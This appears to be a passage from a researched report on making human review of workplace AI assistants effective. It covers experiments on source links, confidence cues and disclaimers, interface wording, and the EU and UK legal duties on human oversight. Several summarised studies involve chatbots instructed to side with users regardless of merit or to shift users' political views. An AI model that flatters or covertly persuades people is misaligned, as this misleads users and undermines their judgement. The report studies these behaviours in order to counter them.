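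People say they check sources at least sometimes. In a survey of 1,000 regular AI users in the US, also by Warren and colleagues, looking up more information online and reviewing the AI's sources were among the most common ways of verifying an answer. Asking the AI how confident it was ranked among the least common. Fourteen people said they always verified answers, and 39 said they never did. These figures don't show how often people open a given link, and people may remember being more careful than they were.

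The medical experiment logged real clicks, but its participants were taking a test with the links and a search panel in front of them. An employee who wants to book a flight has less reason to investigate. The Bloomberg team reports ratings and user retention for five months of use at work, but not how often users opened a source. An organisation can count this in its own logs. If employees open the source for 5% of answers, and do so equally often for right and wrong ones, links can prevent at most 5% of the errors, even if everyone who looks notices the problem.

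Links may also reassure people who never open them. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues on explanations, sources and inconsistencies, in which sources made people more confident in the answers. People who checked the sources became better at deciding when to rely on the AI, though some still followed wrong answers.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) draws two further findings from the same experiment. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also treated inconsistencies as a sign that an answer might be unreliable, which gives designers a reason to show conflicts between documents. An employee who is told that one leave policy allows 10 days and another allows 5 has a reason to ask which applies, but would not see the conflict if the reply gave only one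 figure.

More detailed sourcing doesn't necessarily lead to more careful work. PaperTrail breaks an AI answer into separate claims and matches them with claims in the source papers. It points out unsupported statements and relevant findings that the answer omitted. Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and the other with an interface that linked sentences to source passages.

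The researchers trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with ordinary links (3.68 compared with 4.22 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't edit the draft more. On a similarity scale where 1 means no changes to the draft, the final text scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links, a difference that could easily be chance. They also found PaperTrail harder to use.

Lack of time seems to have been a large part of the problem. The instructions suggested 20 minutes for each task, the system responded slowly, and more than half of the participants mentioned time constraints. One participant reported relying on the AI more and checking less than usual because of the time limit. An approver with a long queue could likewise become more suspicious of the drafts without having more time to investigate them.

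The amount of editing is a rough measure of reliance, because a person who checks a sentence and finds it correct has no reason to change it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't measure how many errors remained in the final texts. They also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who had rushed through the tasks without using the interface. Excluding them makes sense when testing the software's features, but an office will also have users who rush.

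### Why the findings conflict

The experimental results seem to conflict on whether these aids help, partly because the tasks differed in difficulty. A person without medical training can open a page about a disease and still misunderstand it, so more checking may not produce more right answers. Most employees can understand a sentence about how many leave days carry over, so source links should be more useful for catching a payout the AI invented than they were for the medical questions. That advantage should not extend to answers based on an expired policy.

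The quality of the signal also matters. The medical experiment used GPT-4o mini's uncorrected scores, which could be high on wrong answers. The U-Lens team trained its score on examples that another model had checked against web sources, so the marks were more likely to point to real errors. In an earlier study of programmers, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that highlighting code likely to need editing helped people work faster, but highlighting words the model had given a low probability did not. An organisation could apply this by marking the kinds of detail its experts most often correct, such as dates and limits, instead of every low-probability word.

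What people already know affects how well they can use a warning. The participants in the medical experiment had no medical training. The NASA researchers had scientific training, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded anyone who already knew the papers well. Neither group resembles an HR specialist who reviews leave answers every week. That specialist might make better use of a mark on "10 days", because it would prompt them to recall the current rule.

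Studies also use different measures of success. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. In the medical experiment, word-level shading led people to accept more correct and incorrect answers. If a study reports only how often people agreed with the answers, readers can't tell whether people's judgement improved or their trust in general changed.

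A warning that makes employees more suspicious of all answers could still be worth its cost. Suppose it makes them take 5% more of their answers to HR, regardless of whether the answers are right. Out of 900 right and 100 wrong answers, HR would receive 45 right ones and 5 wrong ones. Checking these 50 at £12 each would cost £600, or £120 for each error caught if HR recognises all five. That is good value if a mistake costs £400, but not if it costs £20. The organisation could get the same result by sending a random 5% of answers to HR, so a confidence signal is worth displaying only if the answers it prompts people to check are wrong more often than those in a random sample.

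### What to show for the leave question

If the model receives only the 2024 policy, most of these aids will support its wrong answer, so the designer needs to add information that could expose the error, starting with the policy's date. The interface could place the quoted sentence directly below the answer with the label "Leave policy 2024", so that an employee asking in October 2026 would see the date without opening anything. The experiments described here didn't test date labels, so the organisation should find out whether employees notice them.

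If the search finds both policies, the reply should mention both: "The 2026 policy allows 5 days. It replaced the 2024 policy, which allowed 10." Otherwise, an employee who remembers the old limit might think the assistant had made a mistake. If the assistant can't determine which policy is current, it should report the conflict and send the question to HR.

Readers cannot learn about the country-specific exception from a confidence score or a source link. If HR has added a sentence about exceptions to the general policy, the quoted extract should always include it.

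Designers have little reason to show employees a confidence percentage, because employees may interpret it in several ways and can't tell from it what to do next. The software can still use the score to select which questions go to HR. An approver could benefit from a specific prompt, such as "Check whether a newer policy exists", because they would then know what might be wrong and which document to look for. The prompt should appear on every answer that depends on a dated policy, including those with a high score.

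## How can the interface make the system's limits clear?

Some limits apply to the whole assistant, such as the topics, document stores, dates and languages it covers. Employees need to know these before they ask, so they can take some questions elsewhere. Other limits apply to a single answer, and employees need to know these before they act on it. For example, the HR store may have been offline during the search, the asker may lack permission to open a relevant document, or two policies may give different figures. Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, similarly distinguish between understanding what a system can do and being told about possible flaws in one response.

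A confidence score doesn't show what the assistant can't access or what the permission filter removed. An employee who sees "10 days" with a score of 85% still can't tell that the assistant has no access to leave balances, or that the filter removed the country exception.

### Before the first question

A scope statement describes what the assistant covers. For example:

> "This assistant searches the HR, travel and IT policies you have permission to open, in English and German. It uses the documents as they stood on 5 October 2026. It can't access your leave balance, emails or chat messages."

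The date matters to someone asking about a policy that HR published on 6 October, and the languages matter because the assistant could miss a rule that exists only in Portuguese. The software should fill in both from the current index, since a statement written at launch will be wrong after the next change to the document stores.

The interface can show where coverage ends by listing a few example questions the assistant can't answer, especially ones that resemble questions it can. For example, the assistant can tell employees how many days of leave carry over but not how many they have left, because that figure is in a personal record rather than a policy. It also can't decide whether to grant someone eight days of leave after a bereavement. A general statement such as "Questions about personal data are out of scope" would cover the leave balance, but many employees wouldn't think of that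 as personal data.

Explaining an AI system to people when they first use it seems to have only a small effect on how they judge it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave 418 people in the UK one of five introductions to an AI system that checks photographs of skin for melanoma. The shortest contained no example predictions. The most candid showed that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the result, even though the skin was the same. Everyone then rated 15 predictions. The candid introduction affected ratings of individual predictions on some measures, but it had no clear effect on overall trust in the system after the researchers allowed for people's general tendency to trust AI.

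Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how closely people's trust in the predictions matched the AI's performance, and the introduction explained another 3%. But part of that difference comes from the measure itself, because the AI did better on some sets than on others. Two people with identical trust would get different results if they had seen different sets. The sets explained 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction explained another 5.4%.

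The researchers also found no evidence that people's judgement improved over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising because nobody told them which predictions were right. Employees often lack this feedback too. Someone who plans a holiday around "10 days" may not discover the mistake until January. Training could provide feedback by giving staff a fluent answer with a working link to an expired policy and asking them to find the current rule. This exercise is untested, but it would at least show them an error they are likely to meet.

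### With each answer

The interface should show the date the policy takes effect next to the quoted sentence, because the date of the last edit can mislead. If someone corrects a spelling mistake in the 2024 policy in March 2026, the file will look newer than a 2026 policy that HR finished in January. The interface should also name the policy's owner, preferably a team, so that the employee knows whom to ask.

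A search report lists the stores that the software searched to produce an answer. Its main use is to show when a search failed. Suppose the HR store doesn't respond and the assistant answers from an old team guide instead. Without a report, the reply looks the same as one based on a complete search. A one-line report is enough: "Searched: team guides. Unavailable: HR policies."

The wording also has to distinguish "not found" from "does not exist", so that the assistant doesn't deny the premise of a question in the way described earlier. The table shows wording for three situations that an assistant could easily confuse.

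| What happened | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| The search found no relevant passage | "The search found no rule on paying out unused leave in the HR policies you can open. There may be one elsewhere." |
| The search couldn't reach the right store | "The HR policies are unavailable at the moment, so this search didn't include them." |
| A current document rules something out | "The 2026 leave policy states that the company doesn't pay out unused leave." |

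When Thakur and colleagues compared their AI judge with human reviewers, the disagreements mainly concerned replies in which the system said it lacked information and then denied that the thing asked about existed. An employee who reads "I couldn't find an exception for your country, so the normal limit applies" will probably remember only the second half. A reply is more useful if it describes what the documents do contain. In the Minecraft test, the model that correctly abstained also listed the four kinds of horse armour it had found, which showed the user what its sources covered.

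If two sources conflict, the notice should give both figures, their dates, and who can settle the matter. If it only warns that "Sources may disagree", the employee still has to find the disagreement.

Employees are unlikely to notice if a note about an answer's limitations is wrong. Łajewska and colleagues asked 160 people to rate answers to ten questions, some of which came with notes on the source, the system's confidence and the answer's limitations. People noticed when the stated confidence didn't fit their own impression of an answer, but not when a limitation note was irrelevant to it. Only about 16 people saw each of the ten versions of the task, so the study could easily have missed small effects. Still, if a language model adds "No conflicting policies found" without checking, employees will have no easy way to tell. Ordinary software should therefore write these notes from the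 search log.

Every reply also needs a visible way to reach a person, even when the reply seems certain, because the wrong "10 days" will look like any other answer. "Ask the HR leave team (replies within one working day)" is better than "Contact support" because the employee can judge whether it is worth waiting. The button should also send the handover record described earlier.

### Documents the asker can't open

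Telling an employee that a restricted document exists can reveal confidential information. Suppose the assistant adds "A document you can't open may affect this answer" whenever the permission filter removes a relevant passage. An employee who sees the notice when asking about redundancies at the Leeds office, but not when asking about Bristol, can guess that the company has a confidential plan for Leeds.

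Vaguer wording wouldn't solve this, because the employee can tell that the filter removed something whenever the notice appears. Sending questions to HR only when the filter had removed something would reveal the same information. A search report can also reveal too much if it counts hidden results or lists a data store called "Leeds closure".

Showing the same notice on every answer would disclose nothing, but it wouldn't help anyone tell which answers are incomplete. It is better for the content owner to decide in advance whether a document's existence is confidential or only its contents. HR could probably reveal that the country exception exists, and adding the sentence already proposed for the general policy would let everyone know about it, regardless of which documents they can open.

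The rule that sends carry-over questions from the excepted country to HR also depends on this decision. If staff there wait a day for a reply while colleagues elsewhere get one immediately, they can work out that their country has a special rule. That does no harm if HR has already said that exceptions exist.

With redundancies, even the existence of a plan has to be kept secret. The assistant could send all questions about redundancies to HR, for every office and whether or not there is a plan. Employees would then learn only that the assistant doesn't handle the subject. HR would have to answer some questions that the assistant could have answered from an open document, but that seems reasonable for such a sensitive subject.

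### A poor reply and a good one

A poor reply to the leave question might be:

> "You can carry over 10 days of unused leave to next year. Source: Leave policy. AI can make mistakes. Check important information."

A good reply, for an employee outside the excepted country, might be:

> "You can carry over 5 days of unused annual leave to next year, unless your country has its own limit.
>
> Source: Leave policy 2026, in force since 1 January 2026. Owner: HR leave team. It replaced the 2024 policy, which allowed 10 days.
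>
> Searched: HR policies you can open, as of 5 October 2026.
>
> Ask the HR leave team (replies within one working day)"

| Poor reply | Good reply | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| "10 days" | "5 days" | The 2026 policy is in force |
| "unused leave" | "unused annual leave" | An employee who meant parental leave can see the misunderstanding |
| No exception | "unless your country has its own limit" | The condition is in the same sentence as the figure, so a hurried reader still sees it |
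| "Leave policy" | Title, start date and owner | The reader can see whether the rule is current and who is responsible for it |
| No mention of the older policy | "It replaced the 2024 policy, which allowed 10 days" | An employee who remembers 10 days knows why the figure has changed |
| No search report | Store and date | The reader can see that the search covered HR policies, but only those open to them |
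| "Check important information" | A named team and a response time | The employee knows how to check |

If nobody has uploaded the 2026 policy, even a reply in the better format will give the wrong limit of 10 days. Only the date on the source would hint at the problem.

### Do general disclaimers help?

The poor reply ends with a warning like those in many AI products. Moveworks, which sells an assistant for employees, offers customers optional messages in three places, partly to remind users to review the sources, according to its help page *AI Disclaimers*. Experiments on such messages have had mixed results.

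The best evidence in their favour comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The researchers gave 400 people two logic questions from the US law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in jars shown in two photographs. People answered on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know the full context. Another group saw uncertain words highlighted, and another got advice that left out the final answer.

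The table covers logic questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Result | No reminder | Reminder to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 66% | 71% |
| Didn't follow the advice when it was wrong | 44% | 56% |

The reminder was the only one of the three designs to significantly improve the balance between following good and bad advice, but the evidence is thin. The improvement was barely significant (p = 0.04) and was one of nine comparisons on the logic questions. The reminder didn't significantly improve final accuracy, and on the jar task it didn't improve the balance either. Participants were also told not to look anything up, so they could verify an answer only by thinking again. An employee with a link to the policy could check the answer against it, if the reminder led them to open it.

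Other experiments suggest that a warning can change people's opinion of an AI without changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. More specific banners, which warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, slightly reduced trust. But these warnings left people about as sure that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

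The specific banners could still have a small benefit. The researchers had planned to call an effect negligible only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's belief that they had been right, the intervals for the two specific banners reached 0.19 and 0.20. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Puppart and Aru, which reports that a short AI literacy lesson didn't reduce overreliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT.

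In the September 2026 preprint *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, however, Orchinik and Rand had 3,208 Americans talk to a model set up to change their minds on a political issue. Some first read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt such models to persuade, and that the models' answers may be one-sided. Without this warning, opinions moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The warning cut that by roughly half and didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no significant difference.

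The two results may differ because people can discount an argument about housing policy more easily than a chatbot's assurance that they behaved well. Neither experiment tested whether a warning helps people reject wrong answers while still accepting right ones, which is what matters most for a knowledge assistant. It makes sense to resist a model that is trying to persuade you, whatever it says. But if a warning made employees equally resistant to an assistant that is right 95% of the time, most of the answers they rejected would be correct.

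Some studies measured only what readers thought of a text. *Always Check Important Information!* found in three experiments with AI-generated scientific information that the type of disclaimer did not affect how people perceived the text. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports that some people in a small survey saw a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, which made them trust the AI more. The survey's ratings are hard to interpret because its 52 respondents rated the influence of a bold disclaimer at 3.40 out of 5 but also gave texts with no disclaimer an average of 3.12.

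An answer's tone can also work against its disclaimer. *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents* (Metzger, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compares the persuasive power of limitation disclaimers with that of an authoritative style. "You can carry over 10 days" sounds authoritative even with a disclaimer below it, so it is probably better to put the condition in the sentence itself.

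### Warning fatigue and crowded replies

People tend to stop noticing a warning that is usually irrelevant. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their reminder may lose its effect over time. Each person saw it only a few times in an experiment that took about ten minutes, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts. They suggest varying when it appears, or showing it only when errors are especially likely.

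Suppose an employee receives 500 answers a year, of which 25 are wrong. If every answer has the same warning, 95% of the warnings appear on correct answers. If the software instead shows a warning only when it finds an old source or a conflict, which happens on 40 answers, 15 of them wrong, about 38% of the warnings appear on wrong answers. The employee then has a much better reason to read them. However, the other 10 wrong answers have no warning, and the employee may assume they are correct. Every reply should therefore keep a way to reach a person.

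The design documentation of Guidewire, an insurance software company, advises against adding a disclaimer when there is no real limitation to communicate. This is good advice for a single answer, but it is hard to follow because the software often can't detect a limitation when there is one.

A more basic objection, which the research supports, is that no usable assistant can list all its limits on every reply. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that marking unsupported and omitted claims cluttered the interface, although the researchers who tested it liked having the information. The earlier experiments with longer explanations showed that extra text can also make an answer more convincing. In *Un-trusting the Chat*, von Reeken, Salous and Abdenebaoui held a design workshop with experts to look for ways to make workplace assistants more transparent without overwhelming users who are short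 of time.

One way to decide whether an answer should mention a limitation of the assistant is to ask whether it could change what this employee does next. The limit might differ in some countries, which could affect what they do, so the answer should say so. The assistant's lack of Portuguese documents probably wouldn't affect them, so it can stay in the scope statement. If the employee later asks for their leave balance, the assistant should explain then that it can't see balances and link to the page that shows them, because few people will remember the scope statement from their first day.

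The search report can be a single line that expands to show more detail. Anything that could change the employee's decision should be visible without a click, because many people won't click.

### What the published guidelines recommend

Most of these elements follow long-standing advice. Microsoft published 18 guidelines for human–AI interaction in 2019. The first two are to make clear what a system can do and how well it can do it. Another is that a system should ask the user to clarify, or offer less, when it is unsure what the user wants. Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, first published that year, advises product teams to set realistic expectations from the start and to give users a way forward when the system fails.

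Microsoft's researchers asked 49 designers to look for examples of the guidelines in 20 popular products. This tested whether the guidelines were clear and relevant, but not whether following them helps users catch mistakes. The melanoma study and the test of limitation notes give only modest evidence that it does.

The advice on what to do when a system fails may be the most useful for a knowledge assistant, but none of these experiments tested it. They didn't compare "not found" with "does not exist", show people which stores a search had missed, or measure how many people used a link to a named team. These features are still worth adding because they are cheap and give employees accurate information they can act on. But until someone tests them, an organisation shouldn't reduce its other checks on the assumption that employees will read the notices.

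## When do laws and professional rules require human review?

Whether the law requires a person to review an AI system depends mainly on how an organisation uses it. In Europe, an organisation has few specific duties if its assistant only explains the leave policy. Many more may apply if the same software decides who can carry leave over, or if its answers influence decisions about hiring, dismissal, credit or public benefits.

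### Two versions of the leave assistant

The European Union's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count leave rights among those terms and give the denial of a leave request as an example of such a decision.

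Suppose the first version of the assistant only answers questions about leave. The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a similar system, which answers new employees' questions about company policies. The page warns that this system, though not used for recruitment, may still be high-risk if it affects the terms of employment, monitors workers or feeds into performance evaluations. Quoting the carry-over limit doesn't change anyone's entitlement, so the leave assistant probably isn't high-risk. That could change if managers used the chat logs to judge how hard employees were working.

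In the second version, an employee asks to carry over eight days and the assistant approves or refuses it. This version is probably high-risk, and adding an HR approver wouldn't change that, because the European Commission includes cases where a person formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output. The Commission also assesses linked components together, so the company couldn't avoid the rules by having one module interpret the policy and another record the refusal.

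The Act exempts some systems in listed areas, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, as long as they don't profile people. One example in the draft is software that notifies a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to end, without suggesting what to do. By analogy, an assistant that only notifies HR that an employee is three days over the limit might be exempt, but one that recommends refusing extra days after a bereavement probably wouldn't be.

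These guidelines are a draft for consultation, and Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines* points out that they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation of the Act, though national regulators will probably follow the Commission's reading.

### Duties for high-risk systems

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) gives the same dates and advises companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates don't depend on when the technical standards are ready.

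A system already in service when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A company that replaces its assistant's language model every few months may struggle to tell which replacement counts as a significant change, so relying on this exception would be risky.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems for effective human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions.

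Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, oversight has to suit the system's risk, autonomy and context. A company could therefore have HR sign off on every refusal of leave but only monitor the approvals.

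The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, although the experiments described earlier show that they can miss many. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that HR has a button for overturning a refusal, but not whether HR uses it when a refusal is wrong.

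Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. (A company that builds its own assistant can be both provider and deployer.) The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists their duties, which include:

- assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitoring the system, and suspending its use if they have reason to think it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
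- keeping the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- telling workers and their representatives before using the system at work
- telling people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

A junior HR worker who needs a director's permission to overturn a refusal arguably lacks the authority that the first duty requires for overseeing the system. *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, adds that people can ask for an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they believe harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it, which will be difficult to provide if HR recorded only "refused".

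### Duties that apply to both versions

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of any AI system, so it covers even the assistant that only explains policies. It originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, they have to take measures to help staff develop it, taking into account what staff already know and how they will use the system. Under the new text, organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Teaching staff to recognise an answer based on an expired policy would be a sensible measure, though the Act doesn't prescribe it.

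Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty and for enforcement of the literacy rule. If the assistant and the HR team reply in the same chat window, employees may not know which one wrote "5 days carry over", so each message should have a label naming its sender.

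Human review can remove one of the duties in Article 50. Organisations must disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Mondaq's *The EU's New AI Transparency Rules* notes exceptions for text that a person has reviewed or that is under editorial responsibility. Internal replies to questions about leave wouldn't normally fall under this disclosure rule.

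Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) argues that a label shows readers how a text was produced, but not whether it is true or who takes responsibility for it. A company can therefore label an answer of "10 days" correctly and comply with Article 50 even though the answer is wrong.

Employment law can add further duties. The Act preserves existing obligations to inform and consult workers about new AI systems (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 92*). EU countries can also give workers more protection than the Act does, so a company with staff in several countries may have to consult a works council in one of them before it introduces even the simple version.

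### When does human involvement count under the GDPR?

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has generally prevented organisations from letting software alone make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because regulators doubt that employees feel free to refuse. When a decision is based on a contract or consent, the person must still be able to get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

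An assistant that only explains the leave policy makes no decision, so Article 22 doesn't apply to it. Refusing a leave request could have a legal effect if the employee's contract gives them a right to the days. In their 2018 guidelines on the article, European data protection authorities say that a legal effect can include an effect on a person's rights under a contract.

Under those guidelines, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An HR worker who sees only "Refuse: over the limit", without the employee's note about a bereavement, hasn't considered all the relevant data, even if they read every word on the screen.

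The Court of Justice widened the meaning of "decision" in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score estimating how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the agency could have avoided Article 22 by leaving the loan decision to the bank, which might not have known how the score was calculated.

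The ruling concerned two separate organisations, so it doesn't directly settle what happens when an HR department relies on its own company's assistant. But by the same reasoning, if HR accepts nearly every refusal the assistant recommends without looking at the case, a court could well conclude that the assistant made the decision. A high acceptance rate alone wouldn't prove this, since most of the recommendations may be right.

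The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these are in a separate part of the Commission's legislative package, which the European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating when the AI Omnibus took effect in July 2026.

### The UK's more permissive rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed its rules on solely automated decisions by replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a framework based on safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

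Under the new rules, a British employer can usually let software decide on a leave request without human review. If the decision is significant, the employer must tell the employee about it and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Dechert's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* notes that the relaxed rules don't cover special category data, which includes health information. An employee who asks to carry over extra days because of an illness may therefore be entitled to a human decision.

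A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that meaningful involvement requires a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. An HR appeal after an applicant is rejected is therefore a safeguard, but it doesn't stop the original decision from counting as solely automated.

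Many employers seem not to meet this standard. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment tools. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO found employers often relied solely on these tools, without effective human oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

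The details may still change. The ICO published its draft guidance on the new articles in March 2026. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, a final version is expected later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. A British company may also have to comply with the EU's AI Act if its assistant's output affects staff in the EU.

### Lawyers and financial firms

Professional rules can require a check even when the use isn't high-risk, because they apply to the person who relies on the answer. The American Bar Association's July 2024 Formal Opinion 512, on lawyers' use of generative AI, advises lawyers to verify AI output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts may not have to read every contract if they have already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found the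 summaries accurate.

The opinion interprets model rules and isn't binding, but each US state has binding rules of professional conduct, and courts have their own rules. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* fined the lawyers under a federal court rule that requires a reasonable inquiry before anyone signs a filing. The opinion's advice on sampling therefore wouldn't excuse a lawyer who cited a case without looking it up.

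In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales took a similar position in *Ayinde* and a second case heard with it. It held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist.

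US brokerage firms get some of their rules from FINRA, the industry body that supervises them. In a June 2024 notice, FINRA reminded firms that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. Under one of those rules, a qualified supervisor must generally approve a written communication before the firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. If a broker asks the firm's internal AI assistant about a fund and copies its recommendation into an email to 40 retail clients, the supervisor has to approve the email. The broker's original question needs no such approval, though the firm must still supervise how its staff use the assistant.

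FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, suggests that firms using generative AI log prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and have people check outputs for errors. It also warns about AI agents that act without human approval. The report creates no new legal obligations, but a firm that ignored these suggestions might find it harder to show that its supervision was reasonable.

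### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

An organisation can be responsible for what its AI system tells people, even if nobody reviewed the answer. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, but linked to a page with the actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

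A tribunal in British Columbia ruled against Air Canada in February 2024. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected the argument, and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

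The link to the correct policy didn't protect the airline from liability. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. Similarly, an employer that links to the 2026 leave policy under an incorrect answer of "10 days" shouldn't assume that the employee is responsible for noticing the error.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* involved a customer, however, and this small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. An employee who books flights after reading "10 days" would have to rely on their contract and local employment law, and a court might ask whether they could easily have checked with HR. The case suggests that a company can't blame its chatbot, but it is weaker evidence that every employee could recover their costs.

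Buying the assistant from a vendor doesn't remove the employer's responsibility either. According to Jones Walker, the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 define the deployer as the party responsible for deciding to use a system and for how it uses it, even without technical control. The employer may be able to recover some of its losses from the vendor if their contract allows it. Within the company, managers should agree in advance who is responsible for the documents, the software and the approvals.

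### Binding duties and voluntary standards

Organisations often cite laws and voluntary frameworks side by side in their AI policies, which can make the frameworks look compulsory. The best-known voluntary framework is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It recommends that organisations define who oversees an AI system and document the oversight process, but doesn't specify which answers a person must check. The table groups the main texts by legal force.

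| Text | Legal force | Does a person have to review the result first? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 4 and 50 | Binding in the EU | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | People must be able to oversee and override the system, but don't generally have to approve each output |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding in the EU | Yes, for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies |
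| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Binding in the UK | Usually only if a significant decision uses special category data |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Advice on lawyers' professional duties | Lawyers should verify output to a degree that suits the tool and the task |
| FINRA's rule on communications | Binding on US brokerage firms | Generally yes, for messages to more than 25 retail investors |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Suggestions, with no new duties | It suggests human checks |
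| NIST's framework | Voluntary | No |

A voluntary standard can still have legal consequences. If a customer writes NIST's framework into a contract, the supplier has to follow it. Under the AI Act, the EU's harmonised technical standards are optional, but regulators will presume that a system built to them meets the requirements they cover. Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules, so companies preparing for December 2027 may have to design their oversight before they know exactly what the oversight standard will contain.

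## How can an organisation tell whether its review works?

An organisation can use test questions to measure how often an assistant is wrong. To find out how many wrong answers reviewers miss, it also has to re-examine answers they approved and test the reviewers.

### Building a test set

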